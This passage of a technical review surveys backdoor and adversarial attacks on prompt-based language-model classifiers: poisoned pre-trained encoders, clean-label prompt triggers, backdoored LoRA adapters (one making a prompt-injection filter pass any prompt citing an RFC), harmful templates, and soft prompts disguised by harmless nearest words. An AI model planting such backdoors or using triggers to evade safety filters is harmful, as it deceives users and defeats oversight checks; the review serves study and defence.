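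NOTABLE therefore trains the model to predict particular real words, called anchors, when the trigger is present, without using a template. By default the anchors are positive words, such as "yes", "good" and "harmless", because somebody who later builds a two-class classifier will probably choose a label word with a similar meaning. Five anchors are hand-picked, and a program finds another 25 by nearly the same method AutoPrompt uses to choose label words. With manual prompts, the hand-picked anchors alone gave a success rate of 70.1% on detecting toxic tweets, and the searched anchors alone gave 67.8% on IMDB. Together they gave at least 99.9% on both, so a good part of NOTABLE's success across tasks comes from choosing anchors close to the label words the builder is likely to use.

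Mei and colleagues then fine-tuned the backdoored model on clean data, using 5,000 examples for SST-2, 6,000 for the tweets and 10,000 for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. This is a much harder test of the backdoor's persistence than fine-tuning on 128 examples per class. The table gives attack success rates as percentages. The classifiers with manual and searched prompts used BERT-base, and those with soft prompts used RoBERTa-large.

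| Prompt | Attack | SST-2 | BoolQ | Toxic tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | BToP | 98.5 | 80.1 | 93.5 |
| Manual | NOTABLE | 100.0 | 91.3 | 100.0 |
| Searched | BToP | 86.7 | 15.3 | 76.9 |
| Searched | NOTABLE | 100.0 | 92.3 | 99.8 |
| Soft | BadPrompt | 60.2 | 49.1 | 65.9 |
| Soft | NOTABLE | 99.5 | 88.0 | 99.9 |

The kind of prompt made almost no difference to NOTABLE. Manual and searched prompts differed by at most one point, and soft prompts were only slightly safer on BoolQ. A backdoor in the pre-trained model can thus affect all three kinds of prompt. BToP, however, lost between 12 and 65 points when searched prompts replaced manual ones.

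It isn't clear how far this extends to prompts like "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". Mei and colleagues don't specify which method produced the searched prompts they attacked. For this category, they cite both AutoPrompt and the work of Gao and colleagues, whose automatic templates are much more readable.

The comparison also disadvantages the two older attacks. BadPrompt assumes that the customer uses the classifier as delivered, and retraining it on clean data violates that assumption. BToP relies on trying six triggers in turn and counts any change of label as a success. Mei and colleagues count only predictions of the attacker's target label, and they don't report how many triggers they planted for BToP.

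Mei and colleagues attribute NOTABLE's advantage to its place in the encoder. When they kept the encoder's weights fixed while planting the backdoor, success fell to 35.0% on SST-2, 13.7% on IMDB and 14.6% on the tweets. Fixing the embedding table left it at 99.5% or higher. NOTABLE clearly needs to change the encoder, but that doesn't explain why it beat BToP. They describe BToP as an attack on the embedding layers, but its loss acts on the encoder's output, so it presumably changes the encoder too. Another possible reason is that BToP aims at an arbitrary vector whose label depends on the finished classifier, while NOTABLE aims at words whose meaning is likely to carry over.

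### The same trigger on a clean model

Mei and colleagues also tested their trigger on classifiers built from a clean BERT model. This control separates the effect of the backdoor from any effect the odd token has by itself.

| Task | Success on clean BERT | Success on backdoored BERT |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | 11.2 | 100.0 |
| IMDB film reviews | 18.5 | 100.0 |
| Toxic tweets | 9.2 | 100.0 |
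| BoolQ questions | 9.3 | 91.3 |
| CB inference | 18.2 | 93.9 |
| RTE inference | 47.3 | 100.0 |

On most tasks the trigger has little effect unless someone has trained the model to respond to it. RTE is an exception, with nearly half of the attacks succeeding without a backdoor. The control also shows why the success of BToP and NOTABLE is not evidence that clean models contain universal triggers. Their near-perfect success rates measure how well a trained response survives fine-tuning. Testing whether such a response arises from ordinary pre-training requires searching an unmodified model, as AToP does. AToP's best average success rate was 49.9%.

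The backdoor results support AToP's assumption that effects on the pre-trained model carry over to prompt-based classifiers, but they support the same assumption for conventional fine-tuning. When Mei and colleagues planted eight triggers and fine-tuned the model without a prompt, each trigger succeeded at least 98.5% of the time on SST-2, IMDB and the tweets.

That result bears on why searched triggers did so badly against conventional classifiers. Xu and colleagues suggested that conventional fine-tuning moves the marker token's output vector so far that triggers found beforehand stop working. But if fine-tuning erased the pre-trained model's responses in general, it should have erased the planted ones too. The planted responses may survive only because they are much stronger than any a search can find. The adapted search may also have missed triggers that work against conventional classifiers.

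### When the prompt is the trigger

A rare token such as "cf" looks odd in the middle of a review, and a poisoned training example with the wrong label looks even odder. *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2023) avoids both problems with a method called ProAttack. The attacker adds an ordinary prompt, such as "What is the sentiment of the following sentence?", to some of the training examples from the target class and a different prompt to all other examples, keeping every label correct. The model learns to associate the first prompt with the target class, and at test time it gives that label to any text that comes with the prompt.

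With full training sets, the success rate on BERT was at least 99% on three tasks, and clean accuracy barely changed. With 16 examples per class, the attack reduced clean accuracy more. These are the results on SST-2 for BERT-large, whose accuracy was 88.1% with an ordinary prompt and no backdoor.

| Poisoned examples | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.3 | 81.9 | 84.0 | 81.1 | 80.4 |
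| Attack success rate | 12.8 | 41.1 | 84.2 | 96.5 | 99.6 |

Ten poisoned examples make up more than half of the 16 in the target class, and with that many, clean accuracy fell by almost eight points. In Zhao and colleagues' main few-shot results, RoBERTa-large lost more, falling from 87.9% to 74.3%. The improvement in clean accuracy that they emphasise is over a model trained without prompts, which scored 50.2% on RoBERTa. Compared with the prompted model, the drop on this dataset is large enough for a careful builder to notice.

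The attacker must also control the prompt when the classifier is in use. Someone who posts a fake review can add words to it but normally can't change the prompt that the classifier's owner adds to it. ProAttack's inputs do contain a template, but Zhao and colleagues describe a classifier that feeds the model's output into a new layer, as in conventional fine-tuning. Their results are therefore better evidence about poisoned templates than about prediction through label words.

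Large generative models can learn a task from solved examples in the input, so an attacker can plant a backdoor without training the model. *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) adapts ProAttack's idea to this setting. The attacker changes the wording of the prompt around some of the solved examples that have the target label, then puts the same wording around the user's question. The labels stay correct and the question is unchanged. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) adds a hidden instruction and some matching examples to a normal system prompt, the standing instructions that a chat model receives before the user's message. In both attacks the weights are clean and the backdoor is ordinary text in the prompt, so replacing the prompt removes it.

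### Poisoned adapters

People now often share fine-tuned models as LoRA adapters, small files that a user combines with a public model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these files spread quickly through sites such as Hugging Face without formal review. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) describes an attack in which the attacker takes someone else's published adapter, adds a backdoor without access to its training data, and releases the altered copy.

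Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured how many poisoned examples it takes to backdoor an adapter. The adapter turned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 into a filter that labels incoming prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a chat model. The trigger was a citation, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which made the filter label any prompt as harmless. Lelle added poisoned examples to 546 clean ones. Ten had almost no effect, with a success rate of 1.7%, but 15 gave 31% and 25 gave 100%, with clean accuracy still around 95%. On the 7-billion-parameter version, five poisoned examples gave 58%. The larger model was easier to poison, but these results come from one preprint with only 60 attack prompts in its test set.

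The backdoor also responded to phrases that Lelle had not used in training. Any RFC citation set it off, with an average success rate of 96%, compared with 17% for citations of other standards with the same structure. In Llama 3.2 1B, the same training produced a backdoor that responded to almost any opening phrase beginning with "per". A planted trigger can therefore be broader than its maker intended, and the word that activates it depends on the model. This makes testing harder for defenders, who can't cover every possible word by testing one type of phrase.

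Lelle's work also complicates the account of where backdoors reside. Mei and colleagues credited the encoder's attention mechanism, which lets each position draw on others, but their freezing experiment covered whole encoder layers, which also contain feed-forward blocks, so it couldn't separate the effects of the two. When Lelle replaced the internal values of one feed-forward component in the middle-to-late layers, the response to the trigger fell from 73% to 3%. Replacing the attention component tested had no meaningful effect. The two studies used different models and training methods, so Mei and colleagues may still be right about BERT.

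*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) looks for traces of backdoors in an adapter's weights, which would let a hub screen adapters without running them. Lelle found a simple statistic of the weights that perfectly separated poisoned from clean adapters on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but on the 7-billion-parameter model its score fell to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. A test based on the adapter's responses to sample phrases carried over to the larger model without retuning, but it missed some poisoned adapters when none of the phrases resembled the trigger.

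## Stress tests of automatically found discrete prompts

The evidence on how well a prompt such as "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" would withstand AToP is indirect. Most of it comes from experiments that change one thing about an AutoPrompt prompt (its tokens, the texts it classifies or the model it is used with) and measure how far accuracy falls. The main experiments date from 2023, and none of them inserts a trigger, but they show how much an automatically found prompt depends on the conditions of its search.

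### Deleting and shuffling tokens

*Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts* (Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues, 2023) compared AutoPrompt with prompt-based fine-tuning on a manual template. Both methods used RoBERTa-large and 200 training examples to label sentence pairs as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The pairs came from CB, a collection of short texts, and the larger MNLI. The results are averages over four random training sets.

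AutoPrompt found ten prompt tokens and left the model's weights unchanged. The manual template adds only a question mark, a vertical bar and a comma, and fine-tuning adjusts the whole model. The table gives percentage accuracy after each change to the prompt tokens.

| Change | AutoPrompt, CB | Manual, CB | AutoPrompt, MNLI | Manual, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 95.1 | 37.7 | 65.5 |
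| Deleting one token, by position | 59.4 to 65.6 | 93.3 to 96.0 | 36.6 to 37.9 | 55.4 to 65.4 |
| Deleting all three manual tokens | – | 94.6 | – | 52.6 |
| Deleting the first seven tokens | 57.6 | – | 36.0 | – |
| Deleting the last seven tokens | 51.3 | – | 36.5 | – |
| Shuffling all tokens | 54.2 | 92.7 | 34.3 | 59.3 |

AutoPrompt did little better on MNLI than guessing among three labels (about 33%) even with its prompts intact, so only its CB results are very informative. On CB, removing one token lowered accuracy by 3 to 9 points, and shuffling all ten lowered it by 14. Accuracy fell further the more the shuffled order differed from the original.

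Deleting a few tokens therefore harms the prompts much less than shuffling them. But deleting seven of the ten tokens lowered scores by 11 to 17 points, about as much as shuffling. Ishibashi and colleagues call the prompts highly sensitive to deletion in their abstract and relatively robust to it in their conclusion, and each description fits part of the data.

Deleting one token at random gave an average accuracy of 56.7% on CB, which is lower than the accuracy from deleting the token at any single position. An average over positions can't be lower than all of them, so the random-deletion results probably come from a different set-up or contain an error.

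They also conclude that AutoPrompt's prompts depend more on word order than manual ones. This holds for the two classifiers on CB, but the reason may have little to do with how the prompts were made. The fine-tuned classifier kept 94.6% accuracy with no prompt tokens, so it had learned the task during fine-tuning and hardly used the prompt. AutoPrompt's model can infer the task only from the prompt. On MNLI, where the manual tokens did matter, shuffling reduced both methods' accuracy by about a tenth.

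### Edited sentences and a second dataset

Ishibashi and colleagues also had two annotators rewrite the hypotheses in 100 sampled sentence pairs. One premise mentions a family's eldest boy, and the original hypothesis, "The Wither's only had daughters", contradicts it. Changing the hypothesis to say the family "did not have sons" keeps the contradiction, while "had a boy" makes it an entailment.

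| Sentence pairs | AutoPrompt, CB | Manual, CB | AutoPrompt, MNLI | Manual, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.5 | 95.5 | 40.5 | 71.0 |
| Edited, same label | 55.5 | 93.0 | 43.2 | 66.7 |
| Edited, label reversed | 42.3 | 41.8 | 39.4 | 61.2 |

The edits that keep the label are the closest thing here to a trigger attack, because they change the text but not the right answer. AutoPrompt's performance rose slightly on them. However, this is a mild test, because the annotators were writing ordinary English and weren't looking for words that fool the model.

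Label-reversing edits test for the opposite fault, a prediction that does not change when it should. AutoPrompt's accuracy fell less than the manual method's on these edits because it started lower. Both methods ended up at about 42% on CB, and on MNLI the manual method was still more than 20 points ahead. Ishibashi and colleagues nevertheless call AutoPrompt the more robust method here because of its smaller drop.

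Testing a prompt on a different dataset has a similar measurement problem. A prompt found on CB scored 68.3% there and 36.1% on MNLI, which Ishibashi and colleagues report as a 47% loss. But MNLI is harder for every method, so part of that loss isn't due to poor transfer. A fairer comparison would keep the test set fixed and change the training set.

| Test set | Method | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other dataset |
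|---|---|---|---|
| CB | AutoPrompt | 68.3 | 42.9 |
| CB | Manual | 95.1 | 43.8 |
| MNLI | AutoPrompt | 37.7 | 36.1 |
| MNLI | Manual | 65.5 | 43.4 |

On CB, an AutoPrompt prompt learned from MNLI scored 25 points lower than one learned from CB. Fine-tuned classifiers scored 51 points lower on CB when trained on MNLI, and 22 points lower on MNLI when trained on CB. Both methods transferred poorly between the datasets, but the AutoPrompt prompts did no worse than the fine-tuned classifiers.

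### Moving prompts to another model

Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can Discrete Information Extraction Prompts Generalize Across Language Models?*, kept the task and data fixed and changed the model. They used LAMA, the test of factual knowledge on which Shin and colleagues had tried AutoPrompt, which covers 41 relation types and about 25,000 facts. For each relation, they used AutoPrompt to find five prompt tokens on a source model, then gave the same tokens to other models. They kept only facts whose answers are in every model's vocabulary, which left 11,511 possible answers.

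The 15 models have between 60 million and 1.5 billion parameters. They include masked models such as BERT, left-to-right models such as GPT-2, and models such as T5 and BART that read the whole input and then write an output. The table shows the percentage of facts for which each model's first choice was correct. The last column is for prompts from a search that used BERT-base and T5-large together.

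| Target model | Manual prompts | Searched on the target | Searched on BERT-base | Searched on BERT-base and T5-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 34.82 | 50.09 | 50.09 | 41.13 |
| BERT-large | 35.81 | 49.52 | 47.01 | 40.51 |
| RoBERTa-base | 26.36 | 39.63 | 32.31 | 36.01 |
| GPT-2 | 7.23 | 11.36 | 4.70 | 10.19 |
| GPT-2 large | 15.50 | 12.91 | 17.95 | 22.33 |
| T5-large | 28.21 | 42.00 | 32.32 | 44.51 |
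| Average of all 15 | 22.00 | 32.62 | 26.87 | 29.48 |

Prompts found with BERT-base lost little accuracy on BERT-large, more on RoBERTa-base, and nearly all of it on GPT-2. For comparison, a baseline that always gives the most common answer for each relation scores 26.91%, though no real system could use it because finding that answer requires the test data. With BERT-base's prompts, RoBERTa-base beat this baseline by only five points, and the average over all 15 models was no higher than the baseline.

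The prompts do better when compared with manually written ones. By the published scores, the prompts found on BERT-base beat manual prompts on 12 of the 14 other models. On the two largest versions of GPT-2, they also beat the prompts found on those models, probably mainly because the search works badly on GPT-2. Prompts found on larger models tended to lose more accuracy when used on other models (a correlation of 0.6), and Rakotonirina and colleagues could not explain why.

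### Searching with two models

Rakotonirina and colleagues also ran AutoPrompt with a different model for each of its two steps. BERT-base proposed the tokens and T5-large picked the best of them, so a token had to suit both models to get into the prompt.

The average score over all 15 models rose from 26.87% to 29.48%. Without the two models used in the search, it rose from 24.7% to 27.4%, so the other models also benefited. However, BERT-base's score fell by nine points. The average gain also held on a harder set of facts that excludes those whose answers a model could guess from a name.

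Other pairings did worse. With BERT-base proposing and GPT-2 medium choosing, the average was 26.99%, almost the same as for BERT-base alone. With T5-large proposing and GPT-2 medium choosing, it was 15.98%, below the 18.88% for T5-large alone.

It is hard to predict which pairing of models will work. Rakotonirina and colleagues fixed BERT-base in one role, proposing or choosing prompts, and tried 15 models in the other. The correlation between a model's score with its own prompts and how well the pair's prompts transfer was only 0.22 when the other model chose the prompts and 0.49 when it proposed them, though they call the score a good predictor.

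### Real words, token order and the last token

Rakotonirina and colleagues then compared prompts that transfer well with prompts that don't. They expected real words to help, because AutoPrompt can join word pieces into strings such as "slalomgraphers", which another model may split in different places. Real words made up 81.7% of the strings in prompts from BERT-base alone and 86.0% in prompts from BERT-base and T5-large together. The share was highest, at 88.6%, for BERT-base with GPT-2 medium, but those prompts transferred hardly better than the ones from BERT-base alone.

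They also expected prompts that transfer well to depend less on word order. When shuffled, BERT-base's prompts kept 23% of their accuracy on their source model, and those from BERT-base and T5-large kept 28%. The prompts from T5-large and GPT-2 medium were again an exception, since they kept 36% but transferred worst of all.

Information was also spread less evenly in BERT-base's prompts. Deleting the last of the five tokens caused a huge drop in accuracy, but the drop was smaller for prompts from BERT-base and T5-large. A further guess that portable prompts would be closer in meaning to manual ones was wrong.

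Rakotonirina and colleagues warn that none of these properties has been shown to cause better transfer. T5-large's own prompts are unusually robust to shuffling and deletion, so the paired prompts may have inherited this robustness from T5-large.

A follow-up, *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024), allows a fairer comparison of searched and natural text because the model's weights stay fixed for both. It compares ten-token prompts found by search with natural passages that make Pythia-6.9B write the same continuation, and measures overlap with that continuation using BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1. Shuffling made both kinds of text stop working, reducing the score to 0.03 for searched prompts and 0.02 for natural ones. The last token again mattered most.

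Both kinds of text also contained tokens that could be removed without changing the model's continuation. At least one token was removable in 73% of the searched prompts, with an average of 2.6 tokens out of ten removed. The natural passages, which were much longer, could lose 61% of their tokens.

This seems to conflict with the token-replacement test in *Prompts have evil twins*, which generally disturbed searched prompts more than natural ones. But replacing a token with an unknown-word marker adds something odd to the text, which deleting it does not. The test also measured any shift in the model's output probabilities, and many shifts are too small to change the words the model writes. Together, these results make it doubtful that searched prompts are fragile because they are gibberish. A model that gets all its instructions from a few tokens may depend on their order whether or not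 the tokens make sense.

### Transfer between current models

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 test whether readable prompts found by newer search methods carry over to other models, with mixed results. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) transferred prompts for solving chess puzzles between eight current models. The transferred prompt did better than the plain starting instruction in 31 of 49 pairings, worse in 16 and the same in two.

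A large gain on the source model did not predict gains on other models. The best prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite came from the method that had raised its average accuracy most, from 26.3% to 33.9%, but the prompt made five of the seven other models worse. The prompt for Jev 1.13, a much weaker player that picks from a list of legal moves, improved all seven other models. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, above the 16.3% DeepSeek averaged with the best search run on DeepSeek itself. Lesort and colleagues picked each source model's prompt by its score on the same puzzles they used to measure transfer, so some of the gains may be luck.

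On other tasks the gains shrank or disappeared. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) moved prompts from DeepSeek-V3 to Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1, where they usually still beat the starting prompt but by less. *APO-DD* (2026) searched for prompts that separate overlapping conversations, and some that helped Qwen3.5-9B made Gemma-4-12B perform worse than it did with its starting prompt. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reported that a prompt found by searching on another model lowered accuracy on a hard inference test by 1.4% on average.

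Other studies found better transfer between models. In *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026), all the transferred prompts for models that read images beat a prompt that an older method had found by searching on the target model itself. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut the examples in prompts to the minimum, and the shortened prompts usually worked on other models, although one from Qwen-2.5-32b worked on none of the other five.

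Prompts may transfer more easily within a family of models, as with BERT-base and BERT-large. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) searched for prompts that make creative answers more varied. Prompts found on Qwen3-1.7B also worked on two much larger Qwen3 models. Prompts from Llama and Mistral models gave Qwen3-1.7B only about two-thirds of the gain in variety that it got from its own prompts.

These papers mostly compare a transferred prompt with a plain starting prompt. The unreadable prompts of 2023 did well by that standard, since prompts generated for BERT-base usually beat manual ones. The newer prompts are in ordinary English but still fail on some models, so odd tokens and split words can't be the only reason for poor transfer.

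### Attacks on the template itself

The tests so far damage a prompt at random or move it to a new setting. Shi and colleagues, in *PromptAttack* (2022), instead searched for the most harmful template by reversing the goal of AutoPrompt's method. The attacker needs the model's weights and, as in ProAttack, control of the template. The results below show percentage accuracy on reviews with two equally common labels. The two attack columns differ in how the program combined the candidate tokens.

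| Reviews and model | AutoPrompt | Attack, random replacement | Attack, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT-base | 82.3 | 44.6 | 49.1 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa-base | 85.4 | 46.9 | 44.0 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa-large | 89.8 | 42.4 | 33.0 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa-large | 84.5 | 43.2 | 49.7 |
| Amazon, RoBERTa-large | 87.2 | 42.0 | 46.9 |

A classifier that ignores the review and always gives the same label scores 50%. All but one of these results are between 42% and 50%, the exception being the beam-search template for RoBERTa-large on SST-2, at 33%. Another 12 results with small training sets are between 40% and 50%. Most of the harmful templates seem to make the model useless without making it reliably wrong.

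Even the small shortfall below 50% may be partly an artefact, because the published procedure for random replacement keeps whichever template has the lowest accuracy on the test set. With about 1,000 test reviews, a classifier that guesses will score within a few points of 50%, and the lowest of 50 such scores would typically be about 46%. Shi and colleagues also don't report the model's accuracy with a template of five random words. If that is near 50% too, the search for harmful tokens achieved very little.

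A more readable template generated with GPT-2, "convenience, series disgusting unfortunate disable", lowered accuracy on SST-2 to 49.1%. Two of its words are openly negative, so the model may just be responding to their meaning.

*COVER* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attacks manual templates without access to the model's weights. It applies ten rules, such as misspelling a word, moving the mask token or adding a negative word, and checks whether the prediction changes, with up to 30 attempts per text. Across eight two-class tasks, its average success rate was 96% against BERT-base, 94% against RoBERTa-base and 75% against RoBERTa-large, with each model fine-tuned on eight examples per class.

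These rates are hard to compare with AToP's, which allow only three attempts. COVER's first new template also changes the meaning of the question. It can turn "The sentiment is [MASK]" into "The sentiment is little [MASK]" and put "sad" at both ends. A model that then changes its answer may be responding correctly to the new wording. On one set of fake reviews, average accuracy before the attack was only 62.5%, so many of the correct answers were probably decided by small margins. The attack was much weaker when RoBERTa-large had to detect hateful or toxic comments, with success rates of 28% and 32%.

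COVER offers some evidence that one damaged template can work on many texts. The program records which templates have succeeded most often and tries the top two first on each new text. On one hate-speech dataset, this raised the success rate against BERT-base from 57% to 90%. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues tested whether a harmful template found on one model also harms another.

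### Why harmful phrases may transfer better

AToP's best triggers kept most of their success rate when Xu and colleagues moved them from RoBERTa to BERT. AutoPrompt's prompts lost far more of their effectiveness between the same two model families. The two results come from different tasks and measures, so they are weak evidence that models share weaknesses more than strengths.

A simpler explanation is that an untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a prompt succeeds only if the model gives the right one. Suppose a phrase no longer has its original effect on a new model and just makes its output random. On a balanced two-class task, about half of the correct predictions will change, which counts as a 50% attack success rate. On the factual test, which has 11,511 possible answers, the model will be right about 0.01% of the time.

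If this is right, attacks that need one particular answer should also transfer badly. The question-answering triggers of Wallace and colleagues, which had to produce a planted answer, only partly fit this prediction. The "who" trigger hardly worked on the ELMo variant, but the "why" trigger worked better there than on its source model, so requiring a particular answer doesn't always prevent transfer.

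A prompt that helps two models is better evidence that they have something in common than a trigger that harms both. The trigger may disrupt each model in a different way, but scrambling a model's output can't produce right answers. BERT-base's prompts scored 37.79% on RoBERTa-large, 11 points above the most-common-answer baseline, so the two models must respond to some of this odd text in similar ways.

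This is an inference that no experiment described here tests directly. A direct test would search for a helpful and a harmful template on the same model and task, then try both on a second model alongside a template of random words. AutoPrompt and PromptAttack use the same template format and choose label words in the same way, so the comparison could mostly reuse existing methods.

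## Soft prompts: transfer and attacks in vector space

Anyone can type an AutoPrompt prompt into another model, even if it works badly there. A soft prompt has no words, so moving one means copying its vectors into the other model. Comparing the two therefore helps show how much transfer depends on text.

### Training vectors instead of choosing tokens

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put k extra vectors in front of the input's own embeddings and trained only those, a method they call prompt tuning. If P is the list of extra vectors and E(x) the list of embeddings for the input x, training looks for the P that maximises the average of

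log p(y | P; E(x))

over the training examples, where y is the right answer and the semicolon joins the two lists. The program computes the gradient through the whole network but leaves the network's weights alone.

AutoPrompt uses the same kind of gradient but can only move to the embedding of a real token. In the earlier example of a token swap, the embedding was (0.2, 0.1) and the gradient of the loss was (0.5, −1.0). With a step size of 0.1, prompt tuning would move the vector to (0.15, 0.2), even if no token has that embedding, and then compute a new gradient.

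Twenty vectors have 20 × 1,024 = 20,480 trainable parameters on a model such as RoBERTa-large, whose embeddings have 1,024 numbers each. That is about 0.006% of the model's 355 million parameters. The survey *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) reports that making prompts longer than about this number of parameters brings no further gain on T5-large. Lester and colleagues matched full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, only with the largest T5 model (11 billion parameters). Smaller models did worse with prompt tuning and depended more on the vectors' starting values.

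Prefix-tuning (Li and Liang, 2021) also keeps the model frozen but adds learned vectors at every layer. It trains about 0.1% as many parameters as the model contains, whereas prompt tuning trains less than 0.01% for models with over a billion parameters. A prefix should be even harder to move between models, since the new model needs the same number of layers as well as vectors of the same size. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), another survey, reports that with little training data, prefixes are more sensitive to their starting values than prompts made of real words.

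Freezing the model may improve robustness. Lester and colleagues argue that it limits how much training can pick up accidental word cues, like the ones that made "nobody" a strong trigger on SNLI. They trained on SQuAD and tested on six other question-answering datasets. Prompt tuning did better than full fine-tuning on four, with an F1 score of 66.8 against 54.3 on textbook questions, and slightly worse on two. They did not test triggers, and a soft prompt trained on SNLI could still learn that "nobody" signals a contradiction.

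### Copying vectors into another model

A token remains the same token when it moves between models, because each model looks it up in its own embedding table. But the effect of the 300th number in a vector depends on the weights that multiply it, and there is no reason to expect two separately trained models to use their 300th coordinates for the same thing.

Rakotonirina and colleagues tested this with OptiPrompt, which learns soft prompts for the LAMA facts. On the models used for training, the soft prompts retrieved 43.39% of facts on average, compared with 32.62% for AutoPrompt. Most of that lead comes from the four GPT-2 models, where AutoPrompt's search works badly and the soft prompts were about 28 points ahead. On the other 11 models, the lead was about four points. AutoPrompt was slightly better on BERT-base, at 50.09% against 48.26%.

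Seven of the models have embeddings of 768 numbers, so Rakotonirina and colleagues could copy soft prompts directly from one to another. The table gives the percentage of facts retrieved for four of the source models.

| Target model | From BERT-base | From DistilBERT | From RoBERTa-base | From GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 48.25 | 33.71 | 0.62 | 1.02 |
| DistilBERT | 11.89 | 46.41 | 0.97 | 1.64 |
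| RoBERTa-base | 2.27 | 2.02 | 46.17 | 2.67 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 2.12 | 1.88 | 39.86 | 2.48 |
| GPT-2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 40.57 |
| BART-base | 1.20 | 0.72 | 1.02 | 0.60 |
| T5-base | 4.17 | 4.53 | 4.89 | 2.89 |

Soft prompts copied between unrelated models never reached 5% accuracy. On RoBERTa-base, those from BERT-base scored 2.27%, far below unoptimised manual prompts (26.36%) and BERT-base's AutoPrompt prompts (32.31%). AutoPrompt's text prompts did not always transfer either, as those from BERT-base also failed on GPT-2.

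The exceptions are DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa, small models trained to imitate BERT and RoBERTa. Rakotonirina and colleagues think soft prompts transferred in these cases because each small model started training with the larger one's embeddings. Transfer from BERT-base to DistilBERT was still much weaker than from DistilBERT to BERT-base.

### Nearest words can mislead

One way around the problem is to replace each learned vector with the nearest token and transfer the resulting text. When Rakotonirina and colleagues tried this conversion with randomly initialized vectors trained on BERT-base, accuracy on BERT-base itself fell from 48.26% to 1.21%. When training started from real tokens instead, the nearest tokens at the end were always the starting ones, so the conversion discarded everything the prompt had learned.

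Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the nearest words can be almost anything. They chose a target text t and trained a soft prompt P to minimise

ℓ(P) + γ · ‖P − E(t)‖² / L

where ℓ is the ordinary task loss, L is the number of vectors, and γ sets how strongly training pulls the prompt towards the embeddings of t. They used GPT-2 large, five classification tasks and 62 target texts, made up of instructions for unrelated tasks and random sentences from a large text collection.

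With γ = 0.01, average accuracy on SST-2 fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%, and the prompts' nearest words had a 98% overlap with the target text. The hardest task was sorting questions by the type of answer they need, where accuracy fell from 88.0% to 86.0% and the overlap was 86%. The nearest text to one prompt for rating films on a five-point scale was a line of computer code, but the prompt's accuracy of 50.5% was normal for that task. Prompts tied to a correct description of the task did no better than prompts tied to irrelevant text.

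This is possible because many different vectors share the same nearest token. Suppose token A has the embedding (1, 0) and token B has (0, 1). The vectors (0.9, 0.3) and (0.8, −0.2) are both nearest to A, but the network receives different numbers and can respond differently. Khashabi and colleagues suggest that deep networks can turn such small differences into very different outputs. In their tests, larger models lost less accuracy under the constraint. Prompts of only four tokens were too short for training to bring them close to the target text without losing accuracy.

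The words nearest to a soft prompt are sometimes meaningful when training doesn't push the prompt toward a chosen text. Lester and colleagues often found the class labels among them, and prompts trained on BoolQ, which has many science questions, lay near words such as "science" and "technology". But these words can't establish what a prompt does. Khashabi and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants and shows customers a harmless description as its nearest text, although the prompt discriminates against a minority group. Reading the nearest words would be an equally poor check for a poisoned prompt such as BadPrompt's.

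### Similar tasks and translated prompts

Soft prompts carry over to similar tasks on the same model. *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2021) trained prompts for 17 tasks on RoBERTa-large and the 11-billion-parameter T5 and reused them unchanged on other tasks. Prompts reused on the same type of task, such as a different set of reviews, generally worked well and sometimes beat a prompt trained on the target task. Prompts reused on a different type of task often did no better than random vectors.

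Su and colleagues trained a projector, a small neural network that converts a RoBERTa prompt into a T5 prompt. They trained the most useful version on one task, by running the converted prompt on T5 and correcting the projector whenever T5 gave a wrong answer. The table shows T5's resulting percentage accuracy on tasks not used to train the projector.

| Target task | T5's own prompt | Random vectors | Projector trained on laptop reviews | Projector trained on MNLI |
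|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | 97.4 | 49.0 | 89.3 | 48.8 |
| IMDB film reviews | 96.5 | 49.7 | 82.9 | 49.7 |
| Restaurant reviews | 88.1 | 17.0 | 85.7 | 17.0 |
| SNLI inference | 93.4 | 31.9 | 33.6 | 88.2 |
| QNLI inference | 95.2 | 49.3 | 50.7 | 82.7 |
| QQP paraphrases | 90.0 | 36.4 | 33.9 | 36.8 |

A RoBERTa prompt contains information that T5 can use, but each projector recovers it for only one type of task. Another version of the projector was trained to make the converted prompt numerically close to T5's own prompt for the same task. It worked on its training task but performed only about as well as random vectors on the others.

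Su and colleagues then looked for a way to predict which prompts will transfer between tasks. They gave a model each prompt without any input text and recorded which neurons in its top three layers had positive activations. They represented each prompt as a vector, with 1 for each active neuron and 0 for each inactive one, and measured the overlap between two prompts as the cosine of their vectors. With four neurons, for example, the vectors (1, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 1) have an overlap of 2 / √(3 × 2), or about 0.82.

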